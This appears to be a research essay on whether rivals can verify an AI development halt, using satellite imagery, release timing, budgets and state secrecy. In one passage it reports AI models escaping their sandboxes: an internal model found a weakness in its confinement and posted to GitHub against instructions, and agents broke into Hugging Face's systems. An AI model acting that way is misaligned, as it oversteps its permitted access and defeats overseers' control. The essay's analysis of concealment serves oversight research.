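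Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips.

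An observer who knew a building's exact power capacity would still be uncertain which type of chip it held. Epoch AI lists the first and third buildings at Google's Omaha site at 79 MW each, but it estimates that the first provided the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips when it opened in 2024 and that the third added the equivalent of 111,000 in 2026. If Google replaced the chips in the older building with the newer kind, it could nearly triple that building's computing capacity without adding any cooling units. A halt that banned only new buildings would therefore allow a large increase in computing capacity, and a rival would have to watch chip deliveries to notice it.

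### What images showed about company claims

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites where the author, a trained imagery analyst, could compare pictures with statements from companies and utilities. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check of the method behind it.

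The first site is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork visible from above was still only nearing completion around August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

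Khazna also pushed back its opening date. It first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April 2025 that the initial phase would be complete in December 2026. The images had already made the first date look unrealistic. A rival could compare images with a developer's statements in the same way to check whether the developer had kept a promise to stop construction.

The second site is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models. The author identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two, and the author inferred from the size of the third that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later statement. Calculations from the cooling equipment gave a much wider range for the whole site, about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW.

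Overhead pictures also showed xAI exceeding its permits, which covered 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, below a new limit of 15. The pictures were useful as evidence because the permits limited something that can be counted from above, which few definitions of a halt in AI research would do.

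Both sites were well documented, and the author knew where they were before looking. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often analysts would miss a site that its owner was trying to hide. An image of Ajman from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, but no announcement had yet linked them to a data centre. The author considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, or to monitoring activity at finished ones.

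Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from them. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, images can't show chips indoors, but analysts can still use images to check construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

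Epoch AI's later results support that reply, though its best estimates also depend on permits and company statements. The reply is good enough for a promise to stop building data centres, but Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for a promise to stop training models.

### Delays that look like restraint

A rival who saw construction stop could still misread the reason. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and a photograph would have looked the same if the company had paused to keep a promise of restraint.

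In April 2026 the Financial Times reported possible delays at about 40 per cent of American AI data-centre construction sites, based on satellite analysis by the data company SynMax. One was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle was developing for OpenAI and that was due later that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no computing power there in July, which is consistent with either account because the deadline had not yet passed.

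Professional trackers also disagree about how much is under construction. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that about 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity was due in 2026 but only about 5 was being built. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, say that two companies alone were building more than that. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, so they have a reason to fault competitors' numbers. They also show how to test a delivery claim. In September 2025 an executive said a 50 MW building in New Jersey was about to be finished, but in mid-December an image showed that half its chillers were still not in place.

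These disputes are about companies that advertise their projects, in a country where many planning records are public. Analysts' estimates can differ by several gigawatts even there, so a rival shouldn't treat a modest slowdown in another country's construction as evidence of a halt.

### What a picture of a working site leaves out

A data centre's appearance changes little once it is finished. Cars in the car park suggest that staff are inside, but don't show what they are doing. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, and individual sites can fall well below that. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that trouble with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter. A rival could have mistaken those outages for a pause in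 training.

Thermal cameras can help because they detect heat, which can show whether equipment is running. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes the company's thermal drone flight over a data centre at Red Oak, Texas, in January 2026. An industry database listed one 52 MW unit as under construction, with a start date in late February, but the thermal images showed it already running. Satellites can also take thermal images. SatVu (2025) released one of a large Texas data centre in which the company could pick out the cooling systems and substations. Both companies sell this service, and neither example shows how often the method fails.

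SatVu's image showed a bitcoin mine. Bitcoin mines also fill large buildings with hot computers, so heat alone doesn't prove that a site is doing AI work. At a known AI site, a rival could infer from the heat that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or serving customers.

It can be as hard for outsiders to identify who uses a data centre as what it is used for. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for any given data centre is often secret. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI's record lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user. A rival might therefore know a data centre's size to within a factor of 1.4 without knowing which developer's promises that information could help check.

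### How much of the world is on the map

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15 per cent of the 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. A year later the database covered 96 sites in several countries, which Epoch AI estimated held 45 per cent of the world's working AI computing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent.

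The other 55 per cent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Data centres below 100 MW attract less press coverage, and together they could hold a lot of chips. A government with its own satellites and analysts could presumably count more of these smaller sites.

A rival relying on public information has to allow for all the AI computing power it can't locate. In late 2025 that was about 12.5 million H100 equivalents, while a training run well beyond the frontier might need only hundreds of thousands of chips. Tripling the coverage in a year was impressive for a small institute, but even the top of the confidence interval for that coverage would leave about a fifth of the world's AI computing power unlocated.

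The database also can't show how likely its analysts would be to find a covert site. They expanded it largely by following news and announcements, which the owner of a covert site would try hardest to prevent.

### Company sites and military sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of AI chips on one campus. Companies' share of the total computing performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The rest had mixed ownership.

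The largest known public-sector machine in March 2025 was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear-weapons laboratory in California. It had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, then the largest company machine. Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest, with computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips. El Capitan would have roughly 4 per cent of that.

These shares are based on machines that researchers could find. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think it includes government machines much more fully than company ones, because governments tend to be more open about their projects. The true public share of declared computing is therefore probably even smaller than 15 per cent. This inference doesn't cover secret machines. A military purpose doesn't by itself make a computer secret,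 since the American government announced El Capitan, which does weapons work, and published its performance.

A state that wanted a frontier project would therefore need to build a machine far larger than any government one in the dataset, or use a company's. If it rented part of a commercial data centre, analysts might already have mapped the building without knowing that the state was using it. A data centre on a military base would need about as much power and cooling as a company's, and a satellite could photograph the same kinds of chillers and generators.

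Military and civilian sites differ in how an analyst would know where to look. In Memphis, the utility published the locations and capacity of substations, a permit limited the turbines, and residents complained about them. In Abilene, there were an air-permit application, a state filing and an executive's remarks to investors. A military site may have none of these, or its owner may be able to withhold them. It may draw electricity through a connection that already serves a large base, and analysts may be unable to tell which of the base's generators power the computers. Some of these difficulties apply to civilian sites too. Permits are less available in many countries than in the United States, and Chinese and Emirati operators often put their substations indoors.

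Suppose, for illustration, that analysts looking at the right place correctly identify a large data centre 90 per cent of the time, and that something leads them to the right place for 95 per cent of covert company sites but only 30 per cent of military ones. Their chance of finding a site is then 85.5 per cent if it belongs to a company and 27 per cent if it is military.

| A search that finds nothing | Detection probability | Confidence that there is no covert site (from 80%) |
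|---|---|---|
| Company site | 0.855 | 96.5% |
| Military site | 0.27 | 84.6% |
| Military site, with perfect identification | 0.30 | 85.1% |
| Military site, with twice as many leads | 0.54 | 89.7% |

Analysts would seldom be looking at the military site in this example, so sharper images would hardly help, but more leads would help a good deal. Leads could come from spies, chip shipments or a computer program that searched satellite images of a whole country. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SemiAnalysis has trained a model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, though the use they describe is measuring American construction rather than finding secret sites. The Federation of American Scientists study describes automatic detection as mostly an idea for the future, since data centres are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

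## When a company stops releasing models

Financial accounts and satellite images give a rival a rough idea of how much computing a developer has. Model releases are easier to follow because the developer announces them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each release new models several times a year, so a rival would soon notice if one of them stopped releasing models, publishing research or reporting progress. The reason would be harder to work out, because a developer that has stopped training and run out of models to release looks the same from outside as one that is keeping its best models to itself.

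### Pauses and releases in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It told the public on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

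OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The launch could go ahead without the run, which was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release because the model was unusually good at hacking, and it announced that delay on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

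Anthropic also suspended part of its training after its models gained access to real computer systems during tests. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for several weeks it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the simulated tasks a model practises on. It published this on 31 August, after most of the training had resumed, and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

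The clearest mismatch between releases and training came in September. An OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models from 20 September to 1 October. These dates are inferred from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company. The release list on OpenAI's website shows three models released during the pause: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra, on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The next new language model on the list, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October, 25 days after training restarted.

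A rival that judged OpenAI's training by its launches would have believed the opposite of the truth for five weeks. Delay alone probably explains this. A finished model still needs testing, pricing and documentation, so a launch reflects training done weeks or months earlier.

OpenAI also cancelled a launch without ending the work behind it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company holds back models, including this one, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by OpenAI's own figures scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). A developer can use an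 unreleased model as the starting point for the next one, so it may lose little progress by cancelling a launch.

The companies' announcements were a poor guide to timing as well.

| What stopped | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of one unreleased model | Over by about the end of June | 20 July |
| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month, from April | 31 August |
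| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | 18 August, after it had ended |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August; the restart on 1 September |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | 31 August, after most had resumed |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Late September; the restart on 23 October |

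Four of these six pauses were over, or mostly over, before outsiders heard of them. Pausing made the companies look careful, which gave them good reason to publicise it, yet they took weeks or months to do so. The delay in reporting the October restart matters more to a rival than the delays in announcing pauses. OpenAI disclosed the restart after 22 days, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on OpenAI's word, would have stayed paused about three weeks longer than OpenAI.

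### How surprising is a long gap?

OpenAI made eight main releases from GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, to GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Those dates are 392 days apart with seven gaps between them, so the average gap is 56 days. The simplest model of release timing assumes that a launch is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. It gives:

P(gap longer than t days) = e^(−t/56)

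By this calculation, a developer releasing models as normal would go 120 days without a release 11.7 per cent of the time, and 180 days 4 per cent of the time. Suppose a rival initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI had stopped releasing models. After 120 days without a release, the rival would use Bayes' rule to raise that estimate to about 90 per cent.

That figure is easy to overrate, because a rival that watches a developer for long enough will eventually see a long gap between releases. Even if nothing has changed, the chance that at least one of seven gaps exceeds 120 days is 58 per cent. The chance is higher if the rival watches several developers.

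Seven gaps are also too few to estimate the average precisely. If launches are random, the true average could plausibly be between 33 and 119 days (a 90 per cent interval), so the chance of a gap of at least 120 days could be between 3 and 37 per cent.

Real launches aren't random, because companies plan them. Suppose instead that each release needs four stages of work in a row, each taking a random time that averages 14 days. The average gap is still 56 days, but long gaps become rarer, because all four stages would have to run late. The chance of 120 days without a release falls to about 3 per cent. A rival using the simpler model would then read too little into a long silence.

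The answer depends even more on which releases the rival counts. If Sol, Luna and Terra count, OpenAI launched new language models on five dates from 3 September to 17 November. That is one every 19 days on average, and at that pace a gap of 120 days would have a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A rival that counted only the Astra models would see one gap of 75 days. Under the simple model, a gap at least that long happens 26 per cent of the time, so it would hardly have attracted attention, even though OpenAI stopped frontier training for eleven days and shelved a flagship during that gap.

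A company can also slow its releases without stopping them. OpenAI says the safety requirements it introduced after July slow its releases. If they doubled the average gap between releases to 112 days, about a third of gaps would last at least 120 days.

These calculations concern a developer that has not promised to stop. Once a developer has declared a halt, a lack of releases is much weaker evidence that it has stopped, because a developer that was cheating would also avoid releases. A new model would invite questions about when it was trained, and a covert project has no need to release anything. Suppose one cheat in ten would release a model that gives it away within a year. A year without such a release would raise a rival's confidence that the halt is real from 80 per cent to only 81.6 per cent.

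### Telling the causes apart

A developer may fall silent for at least seven reasons. A rival that wants to know which one applies needs a second trace.

| Cause of the silence | What the developer is doing | A second trace that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real halt in training | Serving its existing models | It gives up rented computing capacity |
| Safety hold on release | Testing and correcting a finished model | Outside testers or officials have already seen the model |
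| Internal deployment | Using the new model in its own research | Results or code beyond the reach of any released model |
| Shortage of chips | Waiting for hardware, or giving customers priority | Usage limits, higher prices or slower service on existing models |
| Commercial timing | Keeping a finished model for a better moment | A launch within days of a rival's |
| Government order | Complying, perhaps without being free to say so | Foreign customers lose access while domestic ones keep it |
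| Secret work | Building models for a government, or for itself | Computing capacity grows while sales don't; adverts ask for security clearances |

Different observers can see different traces. In August the White House knew that Astra's delay was a safety hold because OpenAI had told it, and outside organisations that test models before release may know as much. Rival companies would normally have to wait for an announcement. Customers would notice a chip shortage almost immediately. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth and said that the new version ran up to 30 per cent faster. A developer severely short of chips would be unlikely to do that, though a more efficient model could explain part of the cut.

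It is hard to prove that a company timed any single launch for commercial reasons, but launches do cluster. TecAdmin counts new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November, and describes OpenAI's as a response to the others. A company can respond that quickly only if its model is already nearly finished. So while rivals saw a quiet October at OpenAI, the company might have been holding back a nearly finished model until the right time to launch it.

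When a company resumes releasing models, the new model provides some evidence about what the company did during the gap. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a cutoff of June 2026, so more than four months passed between the end of its data and its launch. If a developer declared a halt in January and later released a model that could describe the events of March, it must have trained the model after the halt began. Testers would need to switch off web search when checking this, because a model can look up recent events without any new training.

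A training data cutoff before the halt proves much less, because a developer could leave out recent material on purpose. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming tasks can also make a model much stronger without teaching it about recent events. Checking the cutoff would catch a developer that cheated carelessly by resuming pretraining, but would probably miss a careful one that used only reinforcement learning.

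A real halt in development is the hardest cause to confirm because most of the evidence for it is a lack of activity. Even a developer that has halted may keep its rented computing capacity to serve customers. Outside evaluators working inside the company could settle the question more directly.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies have every major model in-house for months before releasing it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that this period could lengthen and that companies may never release some of their most capable systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and it didn't plan to release that model for months.

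They argue that a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't use it. As models get better at such research, the advantage of keeping them private grows, and so does the gap between the best model in existence and the best one on sale. On this view, a developer would have the most reason to stop releasing models when its progress was fastest.

In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many of these may have been variants of a few designs, but the leak is still a sign that only a small part of a developer's work reaches customers. Delaney and Acharya also mention a coding assistant that Google offers only to its own engineers.

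Developers' behaviour in 2026 fits the prediction less well. All three large American companies released new flagships in November, and they need the revenue to pay for computing. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone, but it sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, only to organisations that pass its checks. These cases don't rule out a better model being kept private, but they suggest that commercial pressure still leads companies to release strong models.

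An unreleased model can leave traces of its own, sometimes by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the same model's behaviour. Employees had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest rules called for results to be posted on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, then posted its method on GitHub.

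OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in several record-breaking entries. One contestant was Claude Opus 4.7, run by the company Prime Intellect, which credited the post in its entry. OpenAI's competitors could therefore briefly see part of what an unreleased model could do. Rivals can't count on such accidents, and OpenAI has since tightened the controls that failed to prevent this one.

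After this and similar incidents, OpenAI stopped its employees from using the model. It built new monitoring, tested it on replays of the earlier misbehaviour, and then restored limited access. It disclosed this on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access. Nothing that customers could buy changed during this time. A rival that wants to know whether a company has halted internal deployment can therefore learn almost nothing from release dates.

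### The order of June 2026

Governments can also make a developer withdraw its models, and they don't have to announce it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. The order, which the National Law Review describes as an unpublished letter, required Anthropic to get an export licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

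A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, where it normally prints its rules.

Outsiders learned of the order because Anthropic had already released the models, and customers noticed when they stopped working. If the order had arrived a week before launch, no customers would have noticed, and the missing release would have looked to outsiders like a safety hold, a chip shortage or a change of plan. A developer could also falsely blame its silence on a secret order, and a rival would have no document to check.

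The Commerce Department had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. The only public record was a filing in which Nvidia told investors about the order and a $5.5 billion charge. The government relented that July, again without publishing a document.

Anthropic had no listed shares in June 2026, so it had no such filing to make. It listed its shares in November, so a comparable order would now probably appear in its filings if the cost were large enough to matter to investors. An order that only delayed an unannounced model might not meet that test. OpenAI has reportedly accepted a government right to approve certain customers, which could slow a release without an order.

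### Flerov and the physics journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made the best-known inference of secret work from a lack of scientific publications. In 1940 he and a fellow Soviet physicist, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. They reported it in an American journal, but physicists abroad barely responded. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in the university library at Voronezh. Nuclear fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics two years earlier, but the leading American and British researchers now seemed to be publishing nothing about it.

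Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, at first voluntarily, to keep Germany from using them. But they began before the United States had a large bomb project, so the missing papers were weak evidence of how far the work had got.

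Flerov's evidence was strong because so many physicists had stopped publishing at the same time. Suppose a leading physicist has a 30 per cent chance of publishing nothing on fission in a given year for ordinary reasons. If ten of them decide independently, the chance that all ten publish nothing is about six in a million. But their decisions in 1942 weren't independent, because the war affected them all. Many nuclear physicists had moved to radar research, which would also have stopped them publishing on fission, and Flerov could not rule out that explanation from the journals alone.

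Soviet spies obtained British reports on a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941, months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. The reports gave the Soviet government the kind of second trace that Flerov's argument lacked. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, but it is hard to say how much his letter contributed.

The same reasoning could apply to AI researchers. If twenty people who regularly published on training methods stopped within a few months, a rival would have reason to ask who had hired them. But leading AI companies already keep much of their research private, so the silence would stand out less than it did in physics in 1940. An ordinary job at one of those companies could explain it as well as a secret government program could.

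When a company sells models to the public, a rival can at least measure how often it releases them, and the company loses customers if it goes too long without a release. Neither is true of a state program that has never released a product. Such a program releases nothing whether it is working or has stopped, so a rival that begins 80 per cent confident that the program has stopped should still be 80 per cent confident after ten years without a release.

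## How states keep programs secret

A state program doesn't need customers, but it does need funding. In the United States, the Constitution bars the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Most of the examples here are American because American rules for secret programs are unusually well documented.

### Black budgets

A black budget is government spending whose purpose, and often whose amount, is secret. American intelligence agencies get most of their money through two programs. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations.

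The U.S. government publishes one budget total for each intelligence program and very little else. The details go to Congress in classified documents such as the annex to *Senate Report 119-51*. Even the totals are fairly new. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, says on its budget page that it had no legal duty to publish the national figure before 2007.

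| Fiscal year (October to September) | National program, $ billion | Military program, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The US disclosed $78.1 billion in intelligence appropriations and a $31 billion Military Intelligence Program budget for fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The combined total grew by only 9 per cent from 2023 to 2026, so a very large AI project funded from either budget in those years would have displaced a lot of other intelligence work.

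The 2027 request is harder to interpret. The military program would grow by 62 per cent, and the government has not said what the extra $19 billion is for. But the whole defence request grew by 42 per cent, so a rival shouldn't find the program's growth especially suspicious.

The two totals also leave out a good deal of secret spending. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion* says the military program excludes some drones whose main purpose is not gathering intelligence. Money for secret weapons is mostly in the ordinary defence budget, where the armed services publish lines labelled simply "Classified Programs".

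States can disguise a secret program by naming the wrong sponsor in the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) describes a secret program called Vesper Lillet, which on paper belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services but was actually a joint project of two spy agencies to intercept signals. The program became public through a fraud indictment.

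### Accounts that agencies may alter

Federal agencies publish yearly accounts of their spending under rules written by the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB). Since October 2018, FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018) has let agencies alter the published figures to protect classified information.

Suppose an agency spends $30 billion on salaries and $10 billion on buildings, including $4 billion on a secret data centre. Under Standard 56, it could report $34 billion for salaries and $6 billion for buildings. The total would still be $40 billion, and the agency would not explain the change. The government could also move the office that runs the data centre into another agency's accounts, which would change both agencies' totals.

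FASAB can allow further changes, including ones that alter an agency's overall result, by issuing interpretations of the standard. It issued one in March 2019. According to FASAB's *Notice of Issuance of Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8* (2019), the interpretation is classified.

Every agency must print the same sentence saying that accounting standards allow such changes, and no agency may say whether it has made any. A rival therefore learns nothing from the sentence. Some commenters on the draft wanted only agencies that had altered their figures to print a notice, but FASAB decided that this would let readers identify those agencies and see when the changes began.

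The Pentagon had asked for help in 2016, when it was preparing for its first full audit and found that normal accounting would expose secrets. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) feared that agencies might have to classify their entire accounts if they followed the normal rules. The Pentagon's inspector general objected that unacknowledged changes would make the accounts less useful. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, thought agencies should black out secret figures rather than misstate them. A rival who saw a blacked-out figure would at least know that something was missing.

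Auditors with the right clearances can still see the true figures. But FASAB dropped a proposed requirement that agencies keep records reconciling the altered figures with the true ones, because it thought this was too detailed for an accounting standard. It still expects agencies to keep adequate records. Anthropic's executives could go to prison for wilfully filing false accounts, whereas an agency that alters its accounts under Standard 56 has complied with the rules.

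### Special access programs

A security clearance lets a person see secrets up to a certain level. A special access program also limits access to a list of approved people, and a high clearance alone doesn't put someone on it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires that each person on the list need the information for their work, and that the list be as short as possible. The department groups programs under broad umbrellas and divides these into compartments and sub-compartments, so an engineer could work on one part of a project without learning what the rest was for.

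The government admits that some of these programs exist. Others are unacknowledged, meaning their existence is secret. FAS cites Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, as an example. The most sensitive programs are "waived" from the normal reports to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defence committees may learn about them.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars a special access program from starting until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice of it. The law also required yearly reports that included each program's cost, but according to a note, this requirement ended in December 2021. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) still provides for reports to Congress and says that waived programs remain under its oversight. So a few legislators should know about even the most secret programs,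 but they can't tell the public.

People who join a program sign a secrecy agreement, and some take random lie-detector tests. Leaking classified information can bring up to ten years in prison, a much stronger deterrent than a company's confidentiality agreement. Contractors may not give program material to members of Congress without approval from the Pentagon office that manages these programs.

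Managers also watch for legal and labor disputes, because these could put a secret on the public record, as the fraud case did with Vesper Lillet. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires staff to report lawsuits that may involve a program. It also requires that managers be told about strikes and discrimination complaints.

### Contractors, front companies and closed sites

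Private companies do much of the US government's secret work. A classified contract can stay out of public federal spending databases, but the supplier may still report the revenue. The defense contractor Northrop Grumman, for example, tells investors about sales from "restricted" programs without identifying them. A rival state could see those sales grow but would have to guess why.

A front company hides the customer as well. In the early 1970s the CIA needed an enormous ship to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The businessman Howard Hughes let the agency use his name, and the cover story was that the ship would mine the seabed. A commercial shipyard built it, and it sailed openly in 1974. Newspapers exposed the operation early the next year, after the ship had recovered part of the submarine.

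In the 1970s, the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, and its cover story was that the ship was mining the seabed. The story was believable because a real mining ship would have looked much the same. A commercial data centre could provide similar cover for a state AI program.

A closed military site is visible to satellites but keeps out journalists and local officials. It may also hinder inspectors. The Department of Defense manual tells staff to protect special access programs during arms-control inspections and overflights, and says that a duty to an international organisation does not by itself authorise anyone to reveal them. A rival with treaty access to a base might therefore still be kept out of the relevant building.

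### The Manhattan Project

The United States used most of these tools together when it built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 130,000 people, most of them in construction and running the factories.

At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had appropriated for other purposes. By early 1944 this was no longer enough, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb. Four senators learned of it a few months later. These seven legislators helped pass the funding without debate, under vague Army headings such as "Expediting Production". A similar number, eight, may learn about a waived program today.

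In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, asked about spending on a huge plant at Hanford in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only in April 1945, after he had become president.

Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, operators watched dials and turned knobs without knowing that they were separating uranium. The name "Manhattan Engineer District" made the project sound like an ordinary Army construction office. After the first atomic test, in July 1945, the commander of a nearby air base falsely announced that an ammunition store had blown up.

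In June 1943 the government also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. Nearly all of them complied, though they didn't have to. The request was risky because it revealed to thousands of editors that the subject was important. The Cleveland Press still published an article in March 1944 about a secret town in New Mexico. It named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the town's scientific leader, but the reporter could only guess what the scientists were making. Army security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaked information during the project.

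This secrecy worked well against the American public and, as far as historians know, against Germany and Japan. It failed against the Soviet Union, which learned far more from spies than Flerov could infer from missing physics papers. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of the Oak Ridge plant. Two physicists at the New Mexico laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and having two sources helped convince Moscow that the design was not an American trick.

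The Manhattan Project recruited scientists too hurriedly to be selective, and the agencies responsible for catching spies coordinated poorly. Oppenheimer also insisted that scientists in different groups at Los Alamos be able to discuss their work, because the bomb's design depended on it. This made the laboratory more productive but gave its spies more to report. A secret AI program would probably face the same choice, since researchers who can't compare results are likely to repeat each other's failed experiments.

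### What a frontier program would cost

The Manhattan Project used less than 1 per cent of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war. Defence spending is now much larger. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) describes a $1.5 trillion request for fiscal 2027 in *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. At that rate, the same share of three years' spending would be just under $30 billion.

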